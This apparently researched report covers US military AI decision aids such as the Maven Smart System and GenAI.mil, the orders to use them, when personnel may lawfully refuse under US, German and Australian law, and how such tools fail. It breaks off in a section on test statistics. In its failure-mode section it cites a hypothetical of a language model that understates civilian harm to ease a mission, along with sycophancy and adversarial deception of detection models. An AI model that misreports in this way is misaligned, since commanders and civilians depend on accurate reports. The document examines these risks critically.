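# Human oversight of military AI decision aids that personnel are ordered to use

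## What are these decision aids, and why can personnel not refuse them?

A military decision aid is software that analyses information and gives a person a finding, a ranking or a recommendation, while that person formally makes the decision. Armed forces have used simpler versions for decades. Current versions use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, propose targets and draft plans, and official documents call them AI decision-support systems, or AI-DSS. The best-known is the American Maven Smart System, but Ukraine, Israel and China also have such systems.

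In an invented but ordinary case, an intelligence analyst at a headquarters starts her night shift and opens the one system her unit uses to handle targets. Forty target nominations (proposals, not yet approved, to consider a person or object for attack) are waiting in a queue. Each entry shows a satellite image with a yellow box around a building or vehicle, a label and a set of supporting reports. She did not choose the software and cannot see how the model arrived at the label, and her commander wants the queue empty by morning. She may reject any entry, but she cannot easily work through the queue any other way.

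The analyst is the user, who works directly with the decision aid. The commander is the officer with legal authority to approve the action that follows.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found no single clean definition of an AI-DSS in the literature and described the systems by what they do. The software organises data of all kinds into a knowledge base, from which it generates information suited to each user's role. Users can also build their own displays and reports. The software shares the same picture with other people and connects directly to existing systems, so nobody has to retype information. It also goes beyond advice by automating some of the steps that put a decision into effect, such as writing and sending the formatted message that assigns a target to a unit.

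It still does not make the software an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Since the 1980s, the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have had a mode that operators can activate to do this against incoming missiles and aircraft. With a decision aid, a person has to approve each attack. Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Requiring a person's approval does not determine how much thought that person gives each decision.

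### From sensor to strike

Military targeting is a chain of tasks that different people carry out. The chain starts when a commander asks for options and ends when an operations staff issues orders to units, according to an outline by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* that Defense One reproduced. Collection comes before most of that chain, and damage assessment comes after it. The software has some part at nearly every point.

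Collection means gathering drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted communications and documents. Maven puts the output of existing sensors on one map. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the programme, said that before such tools his people spent about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it.

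The next step is detection. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects in images, scan the video and satellite feeds and draw a yellow box around a possible target. An analyst is supposed to confirm or correct the label. This step is automated because there is so much imagery. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of imagery from Maxar's satellites alone.

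An intelligence staff then builds a database of possible targets, often thousands of them, along with "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. Maven cross-references public and classified information to suggest possible targets. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how a few mouse clicks turn an object on the map into a detection, which then moves into a workflow for action.

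Target vetting is a separate check that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. Public descriptions of Maven contain much less about this check. Its interface lets an analyst validate a label, which confirms that the box contains a warehouse or a launcher, but not that the building still belongs to the enemy's army. The ownership information may be in a database that nobody has updated, as preliminary findings suggest happened before the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

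A specialist called a weaponeer matches each target with a munition. Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A military lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into air tasking orders, which tell flying units what to do. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco present the 72-hour air tasking cycle as work that AI could shorten in future, so the software probably plays a smaller part in it than in the earlier steps.

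After approval, the user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the effects through the same sensor feeds. Maven also supports the damage assessment, which shapes the next round of target nominations. One system therefore holds the evidence for a target, the options for hitting it and the record of what happened.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to label objects in drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over the work. "Maven" still refers to a wider Pentagon programme that includes the computer-vision models. The platform that users open is the Maven Smart System (MSS), and in this section "Maven" means that platform.

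Sources differ on who owns Maven. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) described the platform as government-owned and Palantir-developed. *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reported a demonstration in which Stanley called it Palantir's own software-as-a-service product. The difference could matter to anyone who wants to inspect the system, since a customer of a service usually sees less of the workings than an owner does.

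The most detailed public official account of the Maven Smart System is a U.S. Marine Corps message to the force, *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025). It describes a single interface on top of a data-management platform, with separate components such as Target Workbench, Gaia and Maverick, and presents the system as a standard tool for coordinating fires across several regional commands. Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, also describes functions that have little to do with picking targets, such as help with the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

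Accounts differ on how much the language model inside Maven does. Palantir connects large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to Maven through a layer it calls the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading model on classified networks and had supplied Maven's language functions up to the time CSIS wrote. CSIS described a model that lets analysts ask questions in plain language, finds patterns across thousands of detections and helps to develop courses of action. Defense One described a smaller role, noting that much of Maven predates language models and citing Joshi for the claim that Claude coordinates other modules and does not itself recommend targets. Air Force Times made the strongest claim, that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike, but gave no source. The CSIS account is the best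 documented, although Palantir wrote much of the documentation.

The model may also have changed. Anthropic refused contract language that would have permitted "any lawful use" of Claude, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. CSIS could not establish which company's model would replace Claude in Maven. Users may well end up working with a different model through an interface that looks the same.

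Maven had about 20,000 users in 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Mazol linked the increase to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Officials credit Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that campaign and 13,000 in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. Those totals do not separate targets that software first proposed from targets that analysts already had on file.

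### GenAI.mil, the office tool

News reports about "mandatory AI" in the US military often mean GenAI.mil, which is different from these decision aids. It is a website that gives almost the whole Pentagon workforce access to commercial chatbots. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department later added ChatGPT and Grok. Personnel use it to write, summarise and research. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reported that troops used it for award packages, performance reviews and emails. One infantry corporal had written whole sets of standard operating procedures with it, and a reservist had produced 60-day training plans.

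Security rules keep GenAI.mil away from most targeting work. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a January message, approved the platform for controlled unclassified information, meaning sensitive material below the level of secret, and barred classified and personal data. It also announced plans to extend GenAI.mil to classified networks, so the separation may not last. Even under these rules, personnel who spoke to DefenseScoop wondered whether they should use it for safety worksheets at rifle ranges or weather analyses before drone flights, where an unnoticed mistake could injure someone.

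By July 2026, some 1.5 million people had used GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that a senior official claimed that figure in September. The department has more than three million personnel.

### Four kinds of compulsion

The word "ordered" covers several different pressures, and the public evidence for them is uneven.

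The plainest reason personnel cannot refuse a decision aid is a direct order to use it, and at least one such order is documented. In June 2026 the Marine Corps announced that from 7 July all units would file their operational situation reports, the regular accounts they send up the chain of command, through an application inside the Maven Smart System (MSS). U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) states that commanders "must activate their MSS licenses" and pick key personnel to do the same. The Marines made the change to save time. Units used to write and merge these reports by hand at every level, and the new application fills in much of the data from existing databases, according to the press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates use of new digital app for SITREPs* (2026). The order appears to have taken effect, since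 Terrill reported in October that the application had replaced the manual process.

That order covers reporting and does not require anyone to work target nominations in Maven. If units have issued orders that do, they are most likely in classified tasking, so it is an inference, not public record, that the analyst with forty nominations must use Maven.

The second pressure is a mandated platform, where an institution chooses one system and builds its budgets and procedures around it. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that would make Maven a program of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. In keeping with the department's January 2026 AI strategy, he wanted AI-enabled decision-making to become "the cornerstone of our strategy" for connecting the forces. The memo moved oversight of Maven to Stanley's office within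 30 days and set almost two dozen tasks due by the end of September.

DefenseScoop, which obtained the memo, tied the September date to Maven's program-of-record status. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story, presented wider adoption as a benefit that Feinberg expected from that status. Some accounts further from the memo's text described the date as a deadline for every service to adopt Maven. Air Force Times, for example, wrote that the memo pushed adoption across all branches by September. As these reports describe them, Feinberg's instructions went to offices and budget holders, not to individual analysts.

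It is unclear whether the change of status happened on time. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper reported that Feinberg had directed the transition, but Harper did not mention its completion. Feinberg had also allowed delays if a task threatened to interrupt service to the forces. The label has been used loosely, since the Marine Corps was already calling Maven a joint program of record in September 2025. Access has widened since the earlier licence, which covered listed commands on one secret network. Under an agreement of 1 October 2026, every Marine command, including the reserves, can get Maven accounts. The Marine Corps "encourages" commands to name someone to lead the work, which is weaker language than it used for situation reports.

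The third kind is an expectation of daily use, as with GenAI.mil. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff in a memo of 9 December 2025 to log in, learn the platform and build it into their workflows immediately. He added that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". (A battle rhythm is a headquarters' routine of meetings and reports.) A senior Army official called the instruction a department-level mandate, but a senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop "I don't feel forced to use it" and said he would not use it until someone explained which tasks it was for. A Pentagon poster from the same week described use as highly encouraged.

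Later statements have been milder still. The Marine Corps' January message authorised GenAI.mil and left Marines free to use other approved tools. In July the service's AI lead, Major Christopher Clark, acknowledged that some Marines used GenAI.mil and some did not. He talked about training and reassurance and did not mention penalties. Hegseth's expectation formally still stands, but it seems to work through pressure from leaders. Whether wording of this sort amounts to a lawful order is a question for military law.

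The fourth kind is dependence, which needs no order. People depend on a tool when the old way of doing the job is gone. Stanley said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*; ExecutiveGov, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Army is moving tasks to Maven from an older command-post system and adding it to the core course for mid-career officers (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*). Officers who learn the job on Maven may never learn the older method.

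Smaller staffs may also make Maven hard to refuse. In exercises, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which drew on more than 2,000. This compares the efficiency of an exercise with that of a war, and CSIS quotes it without an error rate. Still, if headquarters do shrink to fit the tool, 20 people cannot do the work of 2,000 without it when one of them distrusts the software. This is an inference from replaced systems and smaller staffs, as nobody has published a test of how well a Maven-equipped headquarters would manage without Maven.

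A large share of the 100,000 users probably want Maven. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer and co-author of *Beyond Targeting*, told DefenseScoop that Maven is growing "because people like it", and Mazol said much the same about the commands that were asking for access. But a user who welcomed Maven and later came to distrust it would have as much trouble finding an alternative as one who disliked it from the start.

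### Three acts that all go by the name of refusal

Refusing to use the tool means declining to open it or insisting on doing the task another way. The Air Force leader who ignored GenAI.mil refused in this sense, and he mentions no punishment in his account. A Marine commander who kept sending handwritten situation reports after 7 July would also be refusing, in breach of a published instruction.

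Refusing the output means using the tool but rejecting what it produced. For example, the analyst opens the queue, looks at the building in the yellow box, concludes that the evidence is old and removes the entry. None of the published instructions forbids this, and they tend to support it. The Marine Corps' January message makes all personnel responsible for verifying what GenAI.mil gives them and holds users accountable for any product that results. In Maven, human analysts are also responsible for checking the machine's labels. Similarly, a commander who declines to approve a nomination is doing part of the job.

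Refusing to carry out the action comes later and often falls to someone else, such as a pilot or artillery officer who is ordered to strike. That person may never have seen Maven and may not know that software was used in choosing the target.

Of the four pressures, the Marine Corps order, Feinberg's memo and Hegseth's memo concern the use of these aids. The fourth, dependence, also makes their outputs harder to reject, because rejecting one takes time and some independent knowledge of the facts, and an analyst who sees the battlefield only through Maven has little other information to check it against. On paper, however, she could obey every instruction to use the system and still reject all forty nominations before morning, although she would probably have to explain herself at the end of the shift.

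## When may a service member lawfully refuse?

For American personnel, whether a refusal is lawful depends mostly on what they refuse. If an officer orders the analyst with forty nominations to work through them in the mandated system, she almost certainly commits an offence by declining to open it, but rejecting an entry after checking it is part of her job. A pilot who can see that the building he has orders to bomb is a working school must refuse. Cases are harder when someone suspects that the software is wrong but cannot prove it.

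### Articles 90 and 92

The Uniform Code of Military Justice is the federal statute that defines offences for the US armed forces. Courts-martial, the military's criminal courts, apply it together with the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, in which the president sets trial rules and explains each offence. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) reprints the passages on disobedience and summarises the leading cases for lawyers who advise troops.

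Article 90 covers anyone who wilfully disobeys a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer. The officer must direct the command at that person and require a specific act. One court found that an order to follow the instructions of one's sergeants had too little content to enforce, while another held that the word "please" does not turn a clear command into a request. Article 92 covers most other disobedience, including breaches of orders given to a whole unit. It also covers dereliction, which means failing in one's duties on purpose, through neglect or through inexcusable inefficiency. A separate article covers disobeying orders from sergeants and warrant officers.

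| Offence | What the accused must have known | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 90: wilfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer | The order and the officer's status | Five years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge; death in time of war |
| Article 92(1): breaking a general order or regulation | Nothing, since ignorance of the order is no defence | Two years and a dishonourable discharge |
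| Article 92(2): failing to obey another lawful order | The order | Six months and a bad-conduct discharge |
| Article 92(3): dereliction of duty | The duty, or enough that the person should have known of it | Three months for simple neglect; up to two years and a dishonourable discharge if a wilful failure causes death or serious injury |

These are maximum penalties, and courts can impose much less. Ghiotto's *(Un)Lawful Orders* gives the example of a service member who refused an anthrax vaccination and received 30 days' confinement, a reduction to the lowest rank and a bad-conduct discharge. A commander can also impose nonjudicial punishment, a set of smaller penalties, without a trial.

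An order is lawful only if the person giving it has the authority to do so and it relates to military duty, which the *Manual* defines broadly enough to include anything reasonably necessary to a mission or to discipline. The order must not conflict with the recipient's statutory or constitutional rights or serve a purely private end. Military courts have upheld an order that cooks shower before working in the galley and struck down an order to report personal finances while on leave.

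When a service member is tried for disobeying an order to perform a military duty, the court may infer that the order was lawful. The only exception is a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. The accused can contest the inference, but the military judge decides lawfulness as a question of law, and the accused's own reading of the law does not affect the decision. A soldier named New refused to wear a United Nations beret, arguing that the order was illegal, and lost on appeal in 2001.

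The *Manual* gives only that example and does not define the idea. In *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* (2026), Dan Maurer, a retired Army lawyer, found no exact definition of an unlawful order anywhere in American military law. He also pointed out that no article punishes a failure to disobey. A soldier who carries out a criminal order faces trial for the crime itself.

A soldier tried for carrying out an unlawful order may plead superior orders, and the rule differs from the one for disobedience. Obeying an order is a defence unless the accused knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. Lieutenant William Calley, convicted of murdering 22 villagers at My Lai in 1968, said he had been ordered to kill them. The appeal court answered in 1973 that anyone, however limited in intelligence, should have known the order was illegal.

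The two rules together favour obedience in doubtful cases. If an order is unlawful but only an expert would notice, a soldier who obeys has a good defence, while one who refuses has to hope that a judge, months later, will agree with him about the law. Most people in uniform do not know the law well, so they have good reason to carry out the order.

### The tool, the output and the strike

Refusing to use a decision aid has the weakest legal basis of the three refusals because the order requires so little. The Marine Corps' instruction to file situation reports through Maven concerns an ordinary duty and names the accounts that commanders must activate. No one has identified a private right that it infringes. A commander who ignored it would risk a charge under Article 92, and under Article 90 if he then disobeyed his superior's personal order to comply. Distrust of the software would not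 be a defence. Neither would a moral objection to military AI, because the *Manual* rules out conscience, religion and personal philosophy as excuses for disobeying a lawful order. American policy recognises only conscientious objectors who object to war in any form, so it does not cover someone who is willing to fight but objects to one tool.

A service member's best legal argument against an order to use a decision aid would be that the order is "arbitrary and unreasonable", a ground that Maurer quotes from the handbook for military judges. She would have to show that the tool was useless for its purpose. Armed forces routinely order people to use radios and vehicles that break down, and an order to use a tool that is often right but sometimes badly wrong seems closer to those orders than to an arbitrary one.

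Hegseth's memo on GenAI.mil is harder to enforce. A defence secretary can issue general orders, but under the *Manual*, regulations that only offer guidelines or advice may not support a charge, and courts have refused to treat several policy documents as punitive for that reason. "Log in" is a fairly specific instruction, but a statement that AI should be part of everyone's daily routine sounds much more like advice, and it sets no task that a prosecutor could show someone had failed to do.

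Hegseth's position as a civilian creates another gap. *Governing Military Norm-Defiance in a Norm-Defying Presidency* (Maurer, 2024) showed that Article 90 covers only orders from commissioned officers and Article 92(2) only orders from members of the armed forces. Hegseth is neither, so a prosecutor would have to show that his memo was a general order or that ignoring it was dereliction. The Air Force leader who ignored GenAI.mil was therefore probably safe. He would no longer be safe if his own commander ordered him to use it to complete a named task by Friday. Military courts treat an order as an officer's own only if he backs it with the authority of his rank, rather than merely passing on someone else's order.

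None of the leading American cases that the Orders Project collected in December 2025 concerns AI or any other software. They deal with killings, deployments, speeches and the UN beret, so they can be applied to Maven only by analogy. A collection of court decisions would also omit anyone who refused and received only nonjudicial punishment or a poor evaluation.

Rejecting the output is different from refusing to use the aid, since nobody has ordered the analyst to agree with the machine. The legal risk is dereliction of duty. Her duties may come from a regulation, a standard operating procedure or custom. If they include checking each nomination, an analyst who accepts forty entries unread is closer to an offence than one who rejects forty for stated reasons. Rejecting all forty unread would also be dereliction. Honest inability is not an offence. The *Manual* gives the example of a recruit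 who tries hard at rifle training and still fails to qualify, and an analyst who examines an image carefully but misreads it is in a similar position.

Her commander may also overrule her. He has the authority to approve a nomination that she doubts, and in most circumstances he could lawfully order her to forward the entry with her objection attached. If he ordered her to record that she had verified it when she had not, she could refuse with more confidence than she could refuse any other order an analyst might plausibly receive. Signing a false official record with intent to deceive is a crime under Article 107 of the Uniform Code, so the order would direct an offence and lose the inference of lawfulness.

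Service members have the strongest case for refusal when they are ordered to attack people whom the law plainly protects. Under the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, personnel must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. The manual's examples are firing on the shipwrecked and killing defenceless people who have surrendered and are under effective control. The pilot who sees children in the yard of his target is close to these examples, and so is an artillery officer who knows that the coordinates belong to a hospital in use.

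A pilot who knows only that software proposed the target has no such case for refusing. The same manual does not require subordinates to screen orders for questionable points of legality, and it lets them presume that an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary. It also limits the duty to refuse where a subordinate is not competent to judge whether someone has broken the rule. To overcome the presumption, the pilot needs specific knowledge about the building, beyond the fact that a computer chose it.

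### When the tool is unreliable

The same gap between method and target explains why a faulty decision aid seldom makes an order manifestly unlawful. Maurer (2026) takes his account of manifest illegality from the legal scholar Mark Osiel, who describes an order so plainly criminal that the recipient can recognise it without judging the situation. Interpreting an error rate always requires such judgment. If one in five of a model's labels is wrong, the significance depends on what happens after the label, how good the analysts were without the model, and whether the errors fall on empty sheds or occupied houses. Few users know any of this, and under the *Law of War Manual* a person without specific knowledge may presume that the order is lawful.

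Ghiotto argues that the legal standard is too vague and too technical for people without legal training, even when the order is to kill a political rival. Problems with a classifier's precision are much further from common knowledge. Maurer also suggests, from his own experience rather than a survey, that people question an order less when it comes from a high rank, when the task is routine and when they trust the person giving it to have taken legal advice. An order to use a standard platform meets all three conditions. It comes from the top of the department and repeats every day, and most users probably assume that a lawyer approved the system long ago.

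A serious counterargument is that the law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. A commander who said "strike whatever ranks first and don't check it" would be telling a subordinate to skip that step, so the order would be unlawful. On this view, the fault lies in the ban on checking, and the tool's accuracy matters only because its errors make checking necessary.

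The argument works against an order worded that way if there was time to check. There may be no time when missiles are incoming, and then no feasible precaution has been lost, but lack of time is no excuse when a building has been on a target list for six weeks. Even so, an analyst early in the chain may not know whether someone else will check later, and the commander could reply that the analyst saw only part of the process.

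Few commanders will use those words, though. The analyst will hear only that the queue should be empty by morning. The *Law of War Manual* also says that personnel should not read an order as implicitly authorising violations, so she should take the instruction to mean that she must clear the queue properly. If she has forty entries and an eight-hour shift, she has twelve minutes for each. When that is too little, she can finish twenty-five and report that fifteen remain. Working this slowly could get her into trouble with an impatient superior, but nothing in the order as given makes it disobedience.

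A firmer argument comes from the rule that an order must not contradict a lawful order from higher up. Courts have refused to punish people who obeyed one of two conflicting orders when they could not obey both. The Marine Corps' January 2026 message on GenAI.mil makes personnel responsible for verifying the chatbot's output. If a captain told a Marine to send out its summary unchecked, he would be contradicting his own headquarters. A judge could see the conflict by comparing the order with the message, without deciding what counts as feasible. The message covers GenAI.mil, however, and an equivalent text for targeting work in Maven, if one exists, is not public.

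The duty to take precautions can also support the order to use the tool. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether the duty might require commanders to use available AI to question human decisions and prevent mistakes. They have in mind future machines that could refuse human commands. Their claim that such machines will be effectively conscious is speculative, but the legal point does not depend on that claim. If a decision aid catches errors that people miss, refusing to use it may be a failure to take a feasible precaution. The duty to verify therefore gives a user grounds to insist on checking the output, but no general ground to reject the system.

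### Germany and Major Pfaff

Section 11 of Germany's Soldiers Act requires soldiers to obey orders completely, conscientiously and without delay. A soldier who ignores an order is not disobedient, however, if the order violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. Soldiers must not follow an order that would involve committing a crime. Grimal and Pollard contrast this broad right of refusal with the American one, which they describe as limited to clearly unlawful acts.

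The statutory exceptions would do little for a German analyst ordered to use an unreliable decision aid, because sorting intelligence serves an official purpose and clicking through a queue does not degrade her. Freedom of conscience is a more promising ground for refusal, and the leading case on it concerns software.

In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff worked on a military IT project. According to Hebeler's German legal commentary on the case, *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten*, Pfaff believed the invasion of Iraq violated international law and feared the software might support it. When he asked his superior about this, the superior could not rule out that it would and would not discuss whether the war was legal. Pfaff also spoke to a military chaplain, a doctor and the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces. His superior maintained the order to continue,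 and Pfaff refused it.

Accounts of the software differ. Schultz's *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?* describes it as a programme for a weapons system, while DW's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* mentions updates to existing military software. *HU macht Radio*, from the Humanistische Union, the civil-liberties group that took up his cause, names the project as SASPF and calls his part in the war indirect. All three accounts put him at some distance from any weapon, so his position is closer to a Maven user's than a pilot's would be.

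A military court demoted Pfaff to captain in February 2004. Both he and the armed forces' disciplinary attorney, who wanted him dismissed, appealed. On 21 June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him based on Article 4 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which protects freedom of conscience. The court held that a professional soldier keeps this freedom even if he has never applied for recognition as a conscientious objector, so Pfaff could be willing to fight in general and still refuse one task.

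The court asked whether the soldier had made a serious moral decision, based on good and evil, that bound him so strongly that he could not act against it without grave inner distress. It did not judge whether the decision was correct. If a soldier meets this test, the armed forces must offer him an alternative task that he can accept in good conscience.

The court also discussed the Iraq war at length and found "grave concerns" about its legality. Schultz treats those remarks as *obiter dicta*, comments that the decision did not need. Hebeler thinks they had no place in the reasoning, since the test concerns the soldier's own mind. In his view, an objector's legal doubts matter only as evidence that the moral conflict is real, and the conflict is easier to believe if outsiders find those doubts reasonable. The court considered the exceptions for human dignity, official purposes and crime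 but did not rule on any of them.

Hebeler praises the outcome and rejects the fear that it lets soldiers refuse orders at will. A user who only thinks that a decision aid is inaccurate would fail the test, because that is a professional judgment. A user who believes that approving the aid's nominations makes her complicit in killing the wrong people might pass, and documented errors would help her show that the belief is serious. If she won, she would be given different work, and another analyst would take over reviewing the nominations.

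The armed forces adjusted but conceded little. According to Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007), the defence ministry issued internal guidance meant to minimise the effect of such decisions on readiness while respecting conscience. In 2025 the same court upheld the removal of a soldier who had repeatedly refused orders to be vaccinated against COVID-19 (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025). Pfaff waited more than two years for vindication. His supporters say he also had to undergo a week of psychiatric examination, which found nothing wrong.

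### Australia

Australian law is closer to the American model. Under the Defence Force Discipline Act 1982, a person who obeys an unlawful order commits no service offence if he did not know, and could not reasonably be expected to have known, that it was unlawful. Walker-Munro, in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, applies this to orders based on AI advice. He accepts that personnel may presume an order is lawful, but says they must seek clarification if it is ambiguous and, if none comes, act within the laws of armed conflict.

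He does not expect users to understand the software in depth, and compares them to airline passengers who trust an autopilot. The comparison is weak because passengers do not have to approve the autopilot's heading. It also understates what he asks of personnel. He argues that they should be able to take reasonable steps to validate the system's output against ground, air or satellite observation before an order goes out, and that past reliability does not excuse them from checking. This is his view of what the law should require in practice. The statute does not mention AI, and under his analysis, an Australian analyst still has no right to refuse the tool itself.

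### What lies short of refusal

Asking for clarification is the easiest step. Under Army doctrine, which Maurer quotes, soldiers who think an order is unlawful or immoral should find out what it was meant to achieve, if necessary by asking the person who gave it. Asking "do you want these checked, or just forwarded?" may be enough to improve the order. But it can also increase the legal risk of refusing, because a vague expectation that falls outside Article 90 becomes a personal command once the officer replies "forward them, now". The law offers some protection, as an officer may not give an order solely to increase the punishment.

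The question also has to fit the time available. If an order requires immediate action, a service member commits the offence once she has declared her refusal and failed to start. If the order sets no time, a reasonable delay is not disobedience. Someone who announces that she will disobey next week has not yet disobeyed, so her commander has several days to change the order or persuade her to obey it.

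Recording dissent takes little effort and may matter later. If the analyst notes in the log that the imagery for entry 17 is three years old, the commander can act on it, and there is a record that she did her work. If she writes that she believes the strike is illegal and then helps to carry it out, the note may hurt her, because the defence of superior orders fails when the accused actually knew that the order was unlawful. It is safer for her to record the facts about the target and to object on legal grounds only if she is prepared to stop.

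Army doctrine recommends seeking legal advice on complex questions, but soldiers must rely on their own best judgment when there is no time for it. A unit's judge advocate (a uniformed lawyer) normally advises the command, however, rather than acting as the analyst's personal lawyer. Ghiotto thinks judge advocates are poorly placed to settle the hardest questions, partly because of career pressure. Maurer notes that Hegseth dismissed the senior lawyers of the Army and Air Force in February 2025 and said that they would be "roadblocks". The Orders Project connects personnel with outside attorneys, but that is of little use to someone reviewing classified nominations at three in the morning.

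The appeal court in the beret case pointed to slower channels. A service member can bring a complaint under Article 138 of the Uniform Code, or take a concern to an inspector general or to Congress, with legal protection against reprisals. None of these suspends the order. Rockwood, an Army officer who wanted an immediate inspection of Haiti's National Penitentiary, filed a complaint with an inspector general and then went to inspect the prison himself. A court-martial convicted him, and the conviction was upheld on appeal.

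A request for reassignment lets a commander remove the conflict without deciding who is right. Germany's constitution can require an offer of reassignment. In the United States, the commander may refuse, and the analyst must keep working while she waits for an answer. Even a successful request may deprive her of experience she needs for promotion, and the unit loses the person most likely to question the aid's output.

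## How much is known about a tool's failures before people are ordered to use it?

Armed forces generally know what kinds of mistakes decision aids make, but they can seldom say how often the version now in use makes them. An analyst who doubts a particular target nomination needs facts about that target. If she doubts the software itself, she needs results from tests done before she received it or a record of its mistakes since then, and she cannot gather either from her own screen.

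Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI often do not apply to another. The same is true of praise, including good test results. A high score for Maven's image-labelling models, for example, is no evidence of how well its language model works.

### Five kinds of failure

The best-documented failure is wrong or outdated data. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to nominate a Yugoslav arms agency as a target but identified the wrong building, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its former address. No AI was involved, and an AI model would not have helped, since it would have read the same databases. Preliminary findings suggest a similar fault before the strike in Minab.

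Conditions in use can also differ from those in a model's training data. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that did well on images of a single missile seen at a slant. When testers gave it images from another sensor, showing several missiles from almost overhead, it was right about a quarter of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, and that snow could push Maven's accuracy on tanks below 30 percent. Those models are older than the current ones, and no one has published equivalent figures since.

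An enemy can cause errors on purpose. The defence analyst Paul Scharre described a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach a robot without its detection software noticing them. Engineers had trained the software on people walking. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and the software detected none of the eight. In 2022, Ukraine built wooden copies of rocket launchers that drew Russian cruise missiles. Those decoys fooled people looking at drone video, so they show that deception works in combat, but not how well it works against a model. Subtler methods, such as corrupting a model's training data, have so far appeared in experiments.

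Language models add errors of their own. They can fabricate, stating something false in fluent and plausible prose, and they can be sycophantic, giving users the answer they seem to want. A fabricating model might add a non-existent intercept to the summary of a target. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives the example of a system that plays down its estimate of civilian harm because an accurate one would complicate the mission. The memo says that researchers have observed the technical failures it lists in experiments with leading models, and that these failures could plausibly affect military systems. It cites no case from the field, which could be because failures are kept secret or because the systems perform well.

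The last kind of failure arises between systems that may each work as designed. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The battery's software classified the returning jet as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery received no valid reply from the aircraft's identification system. The equipment that would have linked the battery directly to other units had not yet arrived, so its crew had little to check the label against. Maven joins far more systems than that battery did, and a mismatch in how two databases record dates or coordinates could produce an error that appears certain and that no test of either database alone would reveal.

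### The arithmetic of a clean test

Knowing the kinds of failure does not tell a commander how common they are. Suppose that a tool gives a wrong answer with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* correct answers in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who have seen no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run became surprising. By convention they draw the line at a 5 percent chance, so they solve

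(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

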